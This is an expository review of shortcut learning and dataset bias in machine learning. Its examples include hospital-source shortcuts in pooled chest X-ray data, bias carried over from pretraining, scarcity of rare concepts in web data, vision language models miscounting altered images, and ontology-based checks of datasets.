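| | MIMIC | NIH | Share from MIMIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 243,000 | 113,000 | 68% |
| With pneumonia | 16,600 (6.82%) | 1,500 (1.31%) | 92% |
| Without pneumonia | 226,400 | 111,500 | 67% |

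The odds of pneumonia are about 5.5 times as high for a MIMIC image as for an NIH one. Suppose a certain lung shadow is, at both hospitals, 20 times as common in people with pneumonia as in people without it. By Bayes' rule, a patient with the shadow has a 59% chance of pneumonia at MIMIC and a 21% chance at NIH. A model that learned these probabilities from the pooled data would diagnose pneumonia in the MIMIC patient but not the NIH patient, although their lungs look the same.

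A model trained only on MIMIC has no basis for treating the two patients differently, so it would give both 59% if it worked equally well on NIH images. Adding the NIH data can therefore make the model worse at finding pneumonia in NIH patients.

The lower estimate of 21% is right for NIH patients if pneumonia really is that much rarer among them. Compton and colleagues call the link spurious because it isn't physiological and can't distinguish sick from healthy patients within a hospital. It is also misleading if the difference in pneumonia rates comes only from how the two hospitals label their images, or if doctors use the model at a third hospital.

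### How much the hospital can add to a score

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied a more extreme pool, in which 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital were labeled with pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of those from NIH. Part of the difference may come from the labels, because Mount Sinai's counted pneumonia even when a radiologist had mentioned it only as a possibility.

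The team measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Random guessing gives 0.5. A rule that used only the hospital, ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, had an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled test set. A network trained on the pooled data scored 0.931 on that test set, but only 0.805 among Mount Sinai patients and 0.733 among NIH patients. The pooled test set had the same skew as the training data, so the network could score higher by recognising the hospital.

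To isolate this effect, Zech and colleagues drew sets of 10,000 patients from each hospital. They varied each hospital's pneumonia rate but kept the overall rate at 5%, then tested each network on new patients from the same two hospitals and on patients from Indiana.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
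| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more the rates differed, the better the networks did on the pooled test and the worse they did in Indiana. The Indiana figures are rough because only 39 of its patients had pneumonia.

Pooling all the data still seems to have helped. The network trained on both full collections had an AUC of 0.815 in Indiana, compared with 0.725 for NIH alone and 0.756 for Mount Sinai alone, though the margins of error overlap. A model can apparently learn a shortcut from pooled data and still learn more about lungs than it would have from one hospital.

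Data from a single hospital can contain the same kind of skew. At Mount Sinai, the inpatient wards and the emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers. A network could classify images by department with no errors, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%).

### How often a second hospital hurts

Compton and colleagues tested pooling more systematically, with MIMIC, NIH and two other collections, CheXpert and PadChest. They trained networks for nine labels: seven conditions, "any of these" and "no finding". For each label, they treated each collection as the original hospital and added each of the other three in turn, which gave 108 settings. Every test covered both hospitals, so the added data came from a hospital where the model would be used. The researchers divided the test patients into four groups, those with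 and without the condition at each hospital, and measured worst-group accuracy.

Adding data from the second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 settings (43% of the total). Some of the benefit in the other settings came from having more images. When the researchers cut each pool to the size of the original dataset, worst-group accuracy fell in 51% of the settings.

The researchers tested whether the networks were using the hospital as a shortcut by comparing patients for whom the shortcut gives the right answer with patients for whom it gives the wrong one. The shortcut is right for sick patients at the hospital where the disease is more common and for healthy patients at the other, and wrong for everyone else. In 37 of the 47 worsened settings, accuracy rose where the shortcut was right and fell where it was wrong. This is good evidence that the networks used the shortcut, because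 a network that had only become less likely to diagnose the disease would have tended to lose accuracy on sick patients and gain it on healthy patients at both hospitals.

The shortcut was also very easy to detect. A linear classifier could identify the hospital almost perfectly from the internal features of networks trained to detect disease, even for hospitals the network had never seen. The same features gave 70% to 80% accuracy on the disease itself. Another network, trained to recognise the source from only the central 8 × 8 pixels of an X-ray, could distinguish MIMIC and CheXpert images from NIH and PadChest images 99.6% of the time.

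Worst-group accuracy depends on the threshold for answering "yes", which was often too high for these networks. Median worst-group accuracy for pneumonia was only 16%. A lower threshold might have prevented some of the failures, but the researchers used the same procedure throughout so that only the data would differ.

### Why cardiomegaly gained and pneumonia lost

Adding training data from a second hospital almost always improved worst-group accuracy for cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) but often lowered it for pneumonia. The strength of the shortcut can't explain this, because the hospital is a stronger clue to cardiomegaly than to pneumonia. Cardiomegaly affects 17.05% of MIMIC patients and 2.51% of NIH patients, so its odds differ by a factor of eight, compared with 5.5 for pneumonia.

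Compton and colleagues suggest that the core feature matters more. Cardiomegaly is easier to see, with a median worst-group accuracy of 36%, so a network can rely less on the hospital to predict it. In the earlier two-feature example, the model follows the better predictor when the two features disagree. Similarly, the hospital can override a faint sign of pneumonia but not a clearly enlarged heart. The researchers didn't test this explanation, and they note that differences in how the hospitals label diseases could also contribute.

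For most diseases, pooling did more harm when the disease was rarer at the added hospital than at the original one. A formula based on the disease and the ratio of its rates at the two hospitals predicted the changes in accuracy moderately well (correlation 0.57). Adding NIH, where several of the diseases are relatively rare, lowered worst-group accuracy in 59% of settings, while adding MIMIC lowered it in 33%.

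A hospital with few cases mainly contributes healthy patients, but their data can still help a model. *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025) describes a small experiment with tissue images in which one hospital supplied 90% of the rarer class and 10% of the more common one. With 100 images of the rarer class, adding more images of the common class at first raised average accuracy across the groups, because the network learned better features. Accuracy fell again once the imbalance became severe.

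### What balancing the hospitals achieves

The obvious remedy is to make the disease equally common at both hospitals, which Compton and colleagues did by discarding healthy patients from the hospital with the lower rate. For pneumonia in MIMIC and NIH, this removes about 91,000 of the 111,500 healthy NIH images. MIMIC then supplies 92% of both the sick and the healthy patients, so the hospital no longer predicts the disease.

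Pooling had made results worse in 47 of the 108 settings. In 45 of those 47, a balanced pool did better than an unbalanced one, but only 33 of those 45 balanced pools did better than the original hospital alone. Balancing lowered accuracy in 26 of the 61 settings where ordinary pooling had helped. Over all 108 settings, the results imply that balanced pools did worse than a single hospital in about 21, compared with 47 for unbalanced pools.

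Balancing discarded images, which explains some of the disappointing results. When the researchers kept the total number of images fixed, balancing did harm in 16% of settings instead of 27%. They didn't try reweighting, which would have kept all the images.

Balancing also has a subtler limit when a model can't reliably tell which hospital an image came from. Suppose a faint line on an X-ray can come from either a partly collapsed lung (atelectasis) or one hospital's scanner. Even if the disease is equally common at both hospitals, the line is better evidence of disease at the hospital whose scanner doesn't produce it. A model that can't tell where the image came from has to average over the two, and that average will be wrong for a different mix of hospitals. Compton and colleagues found some support for this. Balancing failed most often for atelectasis, and the features of networks trained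 on that label identified the hospital less reliably than those for other labels (93% against 99%).

### Choosing which sources to add

Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, treat pooling as a trade-off between the amount of data and its similarity to the target. More examples usually reduce a model's error, but examples from elsewhere can make the training data less like the patients it will meet. In their simplest version, the distance between the pool and the target is

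d = (n₁/n) × d₁ + (n₂/n) × d₂

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of examples from the two sources, n is their total, and d₁ and d₂ are the sources' own distances from the target. Suppose that 1,500 local records have a distance of 0.1 and an outside source has a distance of 0.5. Adding 1,500 outside records raises the distance to 0.3, and adding 4,500 raises it to 0.4. More sources help as long as the benefit of the extra data outweighs this growing mismatch.

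For the common distance measures that Shen and colleagues analyse, the formula gives only an upper limit on the pool's distance from the target, so two sources that differ from the target in opposite ways can form a pool closer to it than either. They prove that adding a source makes the pool less similar to the target if the source is far enough from it. But greater distance raises only an upper limit on the expected error, so one can't predict from the theory whether adding a particular source will do harm.

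A test of the trade-off used records from 12 intensive care units to predict which patients would die. Each hospital supplied 1,500 training records. Adding hospital 443's records to hospital 243's raised AUC at hospital 243 by 0.08, while adding them to hospital 420's lowered AUC there by 0.01.

Trying every combination of hospitals would take too long, so Shen and colleagues propose a rule for choosing between them:

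1. For each candidate hospital, train a simple classifier to tell its records from the target hospital's, using both the patients' data and their outcomes.
2. Average the probability that the classifier gives to the candidate for the candidate's own records. A value of about 0.5 means that the two hospitals look alike, and a value near 1 means that they are easy to tell apart.
3. Add the hospitals with the lowest values first.

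At hospital 199, a model trained on local data had an AUC of 0.842. Adding data from the three closest hospitals raised this to 0.855, adding data from the three furthest lowered it to 0.826, and adding the same amount of data from a mixture of hospitals left it unchanged. Differences in the hospitals' patient age, sex, race and death rates didn't significantly predict which ones would transfer well.

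The rule is only a rough guide. The correlation between the score and the change in AUC when a model moved from one hospital to another was −0.30, so the score accounts for about 9% of the variation in that change. The test sets had 400 patients each, of whom perhaps 20 to 40 died at most hospitals, so small differences in AUC are uncertain. Adding data from the three closest hospitals lowered worst-group accuracy at hospital 199 from 75.0% to 50.0%, but raised it at hospital 443 from 58.3% to 83.3%. Shen and colleagues suspect that these swings occurred because the groups were small.

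The rule would probably be less useful for X-rays, because a network can tell almost any two hospitals' images apart, so most candidates would score close to 1. A linear classifier trained on hospital records can still show that some pairs of hospitals are more alike than others.

Pooling can reduce the risk of choosing a poor source when no one can tell which is best. In *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs*, Rahman, Ahmed and Ahmed (2026) trained five kinds of network to detect glaucoma, an eye disease, in photographs of the retina, using two of three public datasets for training and the third for testing. Networks trained on the pooled data had an average AUC of 0.695, compared with 0.743 for those trained on only the better of the two datasets and 0.661 for those trained on only the worse. Pools cut to the size of a single dataset scored 0.712, so the extra images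 made no clear difference. The datasets were small, and the researchers repeated each experiment only three times.

The only pool that clearly hurt performance combined the two datasets whose glaucoma rates differed most, 56% and 26%. A source shortcut would produce this result, though three pools are too few to establish that it did. Adjusting the images' colours helped more than pooling did. When the researchers trained on one dataset and adjusted all images to match its average colours, AUC on the other datasets rose from 0.702 to 0.755. They didn't combine colour adjustment with pooling.

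### When pooling clearly helped

In *Leveraging Large-Scale Public Data for Artificial Intelligence-Driven Chest X-Ray Analysis and Diagnosis*, Khan, Tahir and colleagues (2026) compared training on one collection of chest X-rays with training on four. Each training set had 5,000 images per label, so the amount of data was the same. The pooled set took 1,250 images per label from each of NIH, MIMIC, CheXpert and PadChest where the label was available.

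Training on the pool gave an AUC of 0.718 for pneumonia, compared with at most 0.672 for any single collection. On the six labels that all four collections shared, the pool averaged 0.773 and MIMIC, the best single source, averaged 0.752. The gain was partly due to the test images, which came from many sources that the pool covered better. The design also avoided much of the problem that Compton and colleagues found. The pool had equal numbers of pneumonia images from each collection, and equal numbers of images without any finding, so an image's source was of little use in predicting pneumonia.

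Tuberculosis was an exception because all of its images in this experiment came from PadChest. The pooled model detected only 1% of the cases. For their main model, Khan and colleagues pooled 17 collections, but three of the four largest had no tuberculosis images, and several of the small ones were created specifically to study the disease. Recognising an image's source is therefore a good way to predict tuberculosis in this pool. The model found 89% of the cases in its own test set but 8% of the 318 cases at an outside hospital.

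The researchers didn't test whether a source shortcut caused this drop. They point out that they had only 3,929 tuberculosis images and had to duplicate them to reach 40,000, so the model may have trained on too little variety. Fine-tuning on images from the outside hospital raised detection there to 88%, which is consistent with either explanation.

### Connecting the sources

The same problem occurs in robotics, where developers pool recordings from many laboratories. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo et al., 2025) tested three models trained on Open X-Embodiment, a pool of more than a million recordings. When told to put a spoon on a towel, all three consistently picked up a can of Coke instead. Both tasks were in the training data but came from different parts of the pool. The models had evidently learned to choose a task by how the scene looked.

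Xing and colleagues derive how strongly an irrelevant factor, such as the camera's viewpoint, becomes linked to the task. Suppose that two equally large datasets share no tasks and no viewpoints, and that task and viewpoint are independent within each. The strength of the link in the pool, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

4 / (C + 4)

where C measures the variety within the datasets. It is the sum of four entropies, one for the tasks and one for the viewpoints in each dataset. With one task and one viewpoint per dataset, C is 0 and the link is perfect. With four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints in each, every entropy is 2 bits, so C is 8 and the strength falls to one third. The viewpoint still reveals which dataset a recording came from, but that now narrows the task down only to four possibilities.

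A better remedy is to make the datasets overlap. The team fine-tuned a pretrained robot model called π₀ on recordings of one object from one viewpoint and another object from a second viewpoint. When they reversed the pairing, the robot succeeded only 20% of the time and often went for the wrong object. Adding recordings of a third object from both viewpoints raised success to 75% and eliminated the shortcut behaviour, even though the new recordings included neither reversed pairing. Using an image generator to show each original scene from the other viewpoint raised success from 20% to 55%.

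More variety didn't help when the tasks had no viewpoints in common. In a simulation, the number of viewpoints rose from 2 to 10, but each task had its own viewpoint. The viewpoint then identified the task exactly, and success on new pairings of task and viewpoint fell to zero.

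## Skews that pretrained models bring with them

Large pretraining datasets have dominant patterns of their own. Photographs of dogs nearly always show four legs, and in ImageNet a yellow circle is a strong sign of a tennis ball. A pretrained model may learn these patterns and carry them into a new task, even if engineers chose the target dataset carefully. Fine-tuning may overwrite such a skew, but a general model used without further training keeps it, and it can affect the model's answers.

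### What fine-tuning leaves in place

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, created a shortcut they could fully control by adding a small yellow square to some of ImageNet's dog photographs. They pretrained a network on the modified dataset and fine-tuned it on other datasets in which the square never appeared. Then they pasted the square onto test images that the network had classified correctly and measured the *attack success rate*, the share of those images that it now got wrong. If a network classifies 80 images correctly and adding the square makes it misclassify 20 of them, the rate is 25%.

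Across the target datasets, this rate was higher for networks whose pretraining images included the square than for networks pretrained on ordinary ImageNet. The effect was weaker when every layer was fine-tuned than when only the last layer was retrained, but it didn't disappear. Adding the square to more dog photographs made the pretrained network more sensitive to it, but had no clear effect on the network after fine-tuning. A skew can therefore carry over even if it is fairly rare in the pretraining data.

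This fits the theorem about linear models, in which a feature that never appears in the target dataset keeps its pretrained weight.

Salman and colleagues also added the square to the target dataset, evenly across the classes, so that it did not predict the class. This corrected the skew when they fine-tuned the whole network, but only partly when they retrained just the last layer.

More natural features gave similar results. In one experiment, every dog in the pretraining photographs appeared with a person, and no cat did. The team then fine-tuned the network on photographs of cats and dogs without people, but the presence of a person still strongly affected its answers, even after full fine-tuning. The target dataset didn't have the skew, but it also had no photographs of cats with people, which could have corrected the network.

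In another experiment, the pretraining faces were mostly old men and young women. After fine-tuning on equal numbers of old and young women, the network still tended to classify men as old. The CLIP model that Cohen-Wang and colleagues fine-tuned only on women worked well on men, but nobody had deliberately skewed its pretraining data.

Networks pretrained on ImageNet can pick up skews that nobody planted. CIFAR-10 contains small images of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, with no class for tennis balls or chain-link fences. Salman and colleagues pasted a yellow circle or a chain-like pattern onto its test images. Networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 shifted their predictions towards particular classes, while those trained only on CIFAR-10 kept theirs almost evenly spread. The test shows that the skew survives fine-tuning, but not how often it would cause mistakes in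 use, because few real photographs of trucks have a yellow circle on them.

### How much new data it takes

Wang and Russakovsky (2023) are more optimistic in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*. They study two kinds of bias: a spurious correlation between a label and gender, and underrepresentation, where the pretraining data lack one form of the thing the model has to recognise.

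For spurious correlations, they pretrained one network to tell men from women, which made gender prominent in its features. They pretrained three comparison networks to recognise hats, fringes and chubby faces. They then fine-tuned all four on 1,024 CelebA photographs for each of 11 other attributes. They measured skew as the difference between women and men in the *false positive rate*, the share of people without an attribute whom the network labels as having it. The gender network was more skewed than the worst comparison network for earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes, but not for the other seven attributes.

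Pretraining on gender did more harm when the attribute was more strongly linked to gender in the fine-tuning data, and when gender was easier to see than the attribute. More fine-tuning data reduced the harm. The network pretrained on gender and a comparison network became equally skewed after about 512 photographs for earrings, but only after about 4,096 for bags under the eyes, which are harder to see. With all 130,000 photographs, even a network trained from scratch matched the others in accuracy and skew. With less data, it was fairer but much less accurate.

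Since thousands of extra photographs may not be available, Wang and Russakovsky also tried changing the share of women in the fine-tuning data. In their test data, women made up 20% of the people with bags under their eyes. They fine-tuned MoCo, a network pretrained on unlabelled images, on sets of 1,024 photographs, varying the share of women once with new photographs and once by reweighting the ones they had. The gap in the table is how much more often, in percentage points, the network wrongly detected bags under the eyes of men than of women.

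| Women's share of fine-tuning faces with eye bags | AUC, new photographs | Gap, new photographs | AUC, reweighted | Gap, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (same as test) | 0.88 | 46 | 0.89 | 45 |
| 30% | 0.88 | 27 | 0.89 | 34 |
| 40% | 0.85 | 5 | 0.86 | 17 |

An increase from 20% to 30% removed about two fifths of the gap without measurably lowering AUC, and an increase to 40% removed most of the gap but lowered AUC slightly. Reweighting had a similar but weaker effect. Fine-tuning sets of only 128 photographs needed larger changes.

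Gender and eye bags were also linked in the fine-tuning data, so pretraining doesn't account for the whole 46-point gap, and the experiment can't separate the two sources. It does show that engineers can reduce a model's reliance on gender without knowing where it came from, as long as they know that gender is the problem.

Wang and Russakovsky suggest that Salman and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion because they froze most of the network's layers. This explains only part of the difference, since the link between dogs and people persisted after full fine-tuning. The two sets of results are consistent if correction requires both counterexamples in the target dataset and the ability to change the network's features. Deep feature reweighting often succeeds without changing the features, by retraining only the last layer, but that layer can ignore a shortcut only if the features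 keep it separate from the core feature. A network pretrained on old men and young women may have merged age with gender, so retraining the last layer may not be enough.

### Objects that pretraining showed in one form

Wang and Russakovsky illustrate underrepresentation with soap, which comes in bars and in pump bottles. Image classifiers recognise the bars less well. A model whose pretraining images showed soap only in pump bottles might do worse on bars even after fine-tuning on both.

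They tested attributes of faces rather than soap, treating blond and brown hair, for example, as two forms of "light hair". For each of 12 such pairs, they pretrained one network on only the first form and another on only the second, then fine-tuned both on the same 128 photographs, in which the two forms were equally common. On the second form, the network pretrained on only the first had an AUC 0.124 lower, on average, than the other network.

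They then made the second form rare, at 10% of the positive examples, and measured how far its share had to rise to make up for the wrong pretraining. A rise to 30% was enough in 6 of the 12 cases with 128 photographs and in 8 of the 12 with 1,024. A modest amount of relevant data therefore often helped as much as a better pretrained model. This doesn't mean that pretraining had stopped mattering, because the network with the right pretraining stayed at 10% in this comparison.

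A more realistic test used Dollar Street, a collection of household objects from rich and poor countries. The fine-tuning set had 128 images, with 10% (about 13) from Dollar Street and the rest from COCO, whose photographs come mostly from richer regions. A network pretrained on ImageNet recognised 8.4% of the Dollar Street test objects, and one pretrained on GeoDE, a geographically varied collection, recognised 13.1%. Raising the Dollar Street share to 20% (about 26 images) increased the ImageNet network's accuracy to 21.7%.

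All three figures are low, especially since an answer counted as right if the object was among the network's top five guesses. The test had 15 kinds of object, and five random guesses among 15 would include the right one a third of the time, so the networks were presumably choosing from a longer list. Wang and Russakovsky used only one network design, ResNet50, which is very small by current standards, and they leave larger models to future work.

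### Rare things in web data

*Zero-shot* use means giving a pretrained model a task without training it further. The name suggests that the task involves things the model has never seen. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) checked how often those things had appeared in the model's pretraining data.

The study took 4,029 concepts, mostly objects such as "goldfish", from 27 common tests. For each concept, it counted the matching images in five pretraining collections of 3 million to 400 million captioned images. An image matched only if a word search found the concept in the caption and an image-tagging model found it in the picture. The study then compared these counts with the performance of 10 versions of CLIP and 24 models that generate images from text.

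Performance rose in a roughly straight line with the logarithm of the count:

accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(number of training images with the concept)

Suppose b is 10 percentage points and a model recognises a concept 40% of the time after 1,000 images. It would need 10,000 images to reach 50% and 100,000 to reach 60%. The trend held after the team removed the 50 million training images most similar to the test images. It also held for models trained entirely on synthetic images and captions.

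Each point on the team's graphs averages many concepts, so the trend predicts less about any single concept than the neat lines suggest. Rare concepts may also be harder for reasons other than rarity. A wormsnake, for instance, looks much like other snakes. The synthetic data make it less likely that such differences explain the whole trend, but the differences could still explain part of it.

More than two thirds of the concepts were extremely rare relative to the size of the collections. Pooling data from several hospitals can fill gaps because hospitals treat different patients, but adding another web collection wouldn't help much. Web collections all draw on the same internet, so the same things tend to be rare in all of them. Correlations between the collections' concept counts ranged from 0.63 to 0.97, although some collections were over 100 times as large as others and their makers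 had filtered them differently.

Udandarao and colleagues tested the rarest cases with "Let It Wag!", a set of 130,000 images of 290 concepts that were scarce in every collection. All 40 CLIP models they tried did worse on it than on ImageNet, by up to 20 percentage points. The gap seemed to narrow among the larger models, where each additional point of accuracy on ImageNet went with about 1.6 additional points on the rare concepts.

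### Familiar things with one detail changed

Dogs are common on the web, but dogs with five legs are rare. A model can therefore have seen many examples of a thing but only one version of it. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when a picture doesn't match that version. A vision language model, which answers written questions about images, usually builds on a language model that has already learned from an enormous amount of text how many legs a dog has.

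For the animal images, a model listed 100 well-known animals, and an image generator drew each one and added a leg. The researchers discarded unclear pictures, which left 23 birds with three legs and 68 mammals with five. They also altered car and shoe logos, national flags, chess positions, game boards and optical illusions. A seventh set used new patterned grids in which one cell broke the pattern. (Image generators have similar trouble. When the researchers asked one for an Audi with five circles in its logo, it often drew the usual four.)

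The questions were neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?" Vo and colleagues ran the main test on five models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All five scored 100% on a sample of unaltered images. The table gives the models' average accuracy on the main test, along with the score of GPT-5, which was tested later.

| Subject | Five models, average | GPT-5 |
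|---|---|---|
| Animals | 2.1% | 4.8% |
| Logos | 6.1% | 15.0% |
| Flags | 9.3% | 25.8% |
| Chess pieces | 26.3% | 84.7% |
| Game boards | 2.3% | 18.2% |
| Optical illusions | 50.9% | 48.5% |
| Patterned grids | 22.4% | 18.2% |
| Average | 17.1% | 30.7% |

The illusions raise the averages, because those questions have only two possible answers and half of the images are unaltered. A model that always gave the textbook answer would score 50% on them. Without the illusions, the five models average 11.4% and GPT-5 averages 27.8%. More than half of GPT-5's lead comes from chess pieces alone. (GPT-5's scores for game boards and grids are identical, and so are Grok-4's, at 8.9% for both. One of the two columns is probably a copying error.)

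About 76% of all the answers from the five models would have been right for the familiar version. Even when the question drew attention to the number, as in "Is this an animal with 4 legs?", the models were right about altered images 25% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Asking the models to double-check their answers raised average accuracy by only 2.7 percentage points, to 19.8%. Telling them to ignore prior knowledge and answer only from the image raised it by 1.9 points. The mistakes also persisted across repeated attempts. When Vo and colleagues put the same questions to o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 3.7 five times, at least one of the five answers was right for only 27% of the questions. The two models' stated confidence averaged 91%.

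### Expectation or poor counting

A model could score 100% on the unaltered images without counting, by recognising a dog and answering "four", so the perfect scores don't show that the models can count. The low scores on altered images could therefore come from knowledge that overrides what is in the picture, from weak counting, or from both.

There is good evidence that the models' knowledge of a subject contributes to their errors. When they miscounted an animal's legs, 94% of their wrong answers were the number that animal usually has. Removing the background, which makes the subject harder to recognise, raised average accuracy from 17% to 38% and halved the share of answers that fit the subject's usual form. Writing the subject's name above the picture lowered accuracy by 4.5 percentage points.

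Vo and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to tell four-legged mammals from five-legged ones, using the output of the image-processing part of LLaVA-OneVision-S, a small open model. The classifier was right 95% of the time. The complete model scored 50% on the same task and answered "4" for 99% of the five-legged animals. As in the networks that deep feature reweighting corrects, the model seems to contain the necessary information but not use it. However, the five-legged animals were presumably the only edited images, so the classifier may have detected traces of the editing as well as the extra leg.

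Poor counting also contributes to the errors. The models still got more than 60% of the questions wrong after the background was removed. LLaVA-OneVision-S scored only 66% at telling four plain rectangles from five, a task where prior knowledge couldn't mislead it. The patterned grids were new, so the models can't have memorised them, but over half of the wrong answers on these grids matched the pattern of the surrounding cells.

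Vo and colleagues separated the two causes more clearly by showing the models a normal animal and a five-legged one, both correctly labeled, before asking about a new animal. In the strongest version, they also told the models that the labels had been verified and that the new animal had an unusual number of legs.

| Help given | GPT-4.1, accuracy | o4-mini, accuracy | o4-mini, familiar answers |
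|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | 0.2% | 97.3% |
| Two labelled examples | 25.3% | 1.8% | 80.5% |
| Examples, assurance and hint | 60.8% | 8.3% | 13.0% |

With all the help, o4-mini mostly stopped giving the familiar number but still answered wrongly, so it must have had trouble counting the legs. GPT-4.1 improved much more. However, a hint is of little use in practice because someone has to know in advance that the picture is unusual.

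Models trained specifically to count did much better. Moondream-2B, which has only about two billion parameters, counted animal legs correctly 74% of the time, and three such models averaged 36% accuracy across all seven subjects. Relevant training data evidently helped more here than general knowledge. Even these models fell well short of people, who could count the legs almost perfectly after two seconds.

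### Larger models, longer reasoning and the models of 2026

The problem may fade as models grow and learn to reason before answering. The narrowing gap on rare concepts supports this, and so do the chess results. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini, which reason at length, scored 27% to 44% on chess pieces, while the two models that don't scored about 9%. Models also gave fewer familiar answers when they reasoned for longer.

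Other results from Vo and colleagues suggest the opposite. Accuracy rose to about 40% as the reasoning got longer, then declined. Models may reason longest about the hardest images, so the decline doesn't prove that long reasoning does harm. In two families of open models, the larger version gave the familiar answer more often than the smaller one (72% against 59% for Pixtral, and 68% against 53% for Qwen2.5-VL). Vo and colleagues suspect that more knowledge brings more bias. Two pairs of models are weak evidence for a general rule, but KIM, the inference model with a knowledge base, may have done badly on downward inferences for a similar reason.

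A larger model can do better on one kind of question about altered images and not on another. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) reports a separate test with such images. On questions about whether something was present, Qwen3-VL's accuracy was 32% with 8 billion parameters and 74% with 32 billion. On counting questions, it was 15% and 13%. GPT-5 answered 93% of the counting questions correctly for the original images and 15% for the altered ones, and nearly all its mistakes followed prior knowledge. But on industrial images it scored 85% with the altered versions and 73% with the originals, so altering an image doesn't always make a question harder.

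ByteDance Seed's *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) gives newer scores on the benchmark that Vo and colleagues created.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.4% |
| GPT-5.2 High | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro High | 50.6% |
| Seed1.8 | 62.0% |
| Seed2.0 Pro | 77.4% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 were leading models at the end of 2025, and GPT-5.2 did no better on this benchmark than GPT-5 had, so general progress in size and reasoning had not solved the problem for every developer. Seed2.0 Pro, released in 2026, shows that the problem isn't a fixed limit of such models, but its score needs some caution because it comes from the company that makes the model. Vo and colleagues had also put their images online in 2025, so later models may have trained on them or on similar ones. A high score could then reflect training on altered logos and animals more than a general tendency to check the picture.

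Newer models can resist some other kinds of misleading information. *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026) tested eight models on scientific figures, some with altered captions. GPT-5.2 scored 91.3 out of 100 with altered captions and 91.6 without, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91.3 with them and 90.2 without. Yet GPT-5.2 scored 28% on altered familiar images. The two tasks differ in several ways, but the contrast suggests that a model may handle a false statement in its input well and still fail when the false expectation comes from its own training. Developers have since released stronger models, and these scores don't measure how often the newest ones still make such mistakes.

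## Facts, descriptions and generated examples as corrections

Someone who knows what a dataset lacks can put that knowledge into training directly. A list of vehicle types can show that a collection has no tow trucks. A picture of a person drinking from a glass can replace a missing one of a person drinking from a mug. The word "waterbird" can help a model separate the bird from the lake behind it, and an image generator can draw the bird on land. These corrections all require a person, or another model, to identify the gap.

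### Checking a dataset against a list

An *ontology* is a structured list of the kinds of things in a domain and the relations between them. It might record that a fire engine is a kind of fire truck and has a ladder. Vonderhaar, Elvira and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Training Datasets for Machine Learning with Ontologies*, used ontologies to check the training images for a detector of emergency vehicles:

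1. They took the main vehicle types from KBpedia, which combines Wikipedia, Wikidata and five other sources. This gave six categories: medical, fire, police, rescue and mobile communications vehicles, and tow trucks.
2. They made a second ontology of image conditions, such as blur, darkness and partly hidden objects. KBpedia didn't cover these, so they used research papers.
3. They labelled every training image with its vehicles and conditions, and stored the labels in a searchable database.
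4. They counted the images with each label and compared the counts with the numbers they wanted.

The method was tested by training a detector on each of three sets of 504 images, one complete, one without tow trucks and one without haze. The detector trained on the complete set recognised 15 of 16 tow trucks, and the one trained without tow trucks recognised none. Of 15 hazy images, the detector trained on the complete set got 10 right, and the one trained without haze got 6.

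Neither comparison measures a gain from using the ontology, because the researchers created both gaps themselves. The tow truck result was almost inevitable, since a detector that never sees the label "tow truck" in training can't learn to use it. The difference on hazy images is four pictures, which could be due to chance. A stronger test would start with a dataset whose gaps nobody knew, use the ontology to find and fill them, and measure accuracy before and after.

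The check revealed one imbalance that the researchers hadn't planned. They wanted 84 images of each vehicle type in the complete set, but 103 images had medical vehicles and 93 had fire vehicles, because some images contained more than one type.

The database queries counted vehicles and conditions separately, so they couldn't detect a spurious correlation. A collection of indoor cats and outdoor dogs would pass the same check, because it contains cats, dogs, indoor scenes and outdoor scenes. Counting combinations would solve this, but each dataset had 504 images, too few to cover the 34,992 possible combinations of the six vehicle types with the levels of blur, light and other conditions that the team defined.

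A knowledge base can also have gaps. KBpedia listed ambulances but not specialised types, such as vehicles for transporting organs, which the team had to add from Wikipedia. Khan, Breslin and Curry warn in *Towards Fairness in Multimodal Scene Graph Generation* (2023) that a knowledge base may describe animals in detail and plants poorly, or link "nurse" mainly to "female". They offer these as illustrations and don't measure how much harm such skews do.

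### Borrowing examples from similar objects

An ontology can show that a case is missing, but someone still has to find examples of it. In *Detecting Human-Object Interactions via Functional Generalization* (2020), Bansal, Rambhatla and colleagues made new examples from existing ones. Their model had to find the people in a photograph and identify what they were doing with an object, such as riding a bicycle. The dataset, HICO-Det, has 80 kinds of object and 117 actions, which makes 9,360 possible pairs. It covers only 600 of them, and 138 of those have fewer than ten training examples.

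The method relies on the idea that people look much the same when they use similar objects:

1. Describe each of 545 objects by its typical appearance and by a *word vector*, a list of numbers learned from how people use the word in text.
2. Group objects with similar descriptions. One group contained mugs, pitchers, teapots, kettles and jugs.
3. Copy each training example up to five times, replacing the object's name with another from the same group. A person drinking from a glass becomes a person drinking from a mug.
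4. Train a network to predict the action from the person's appearance, the positions of the person and the object, and their word vectors.

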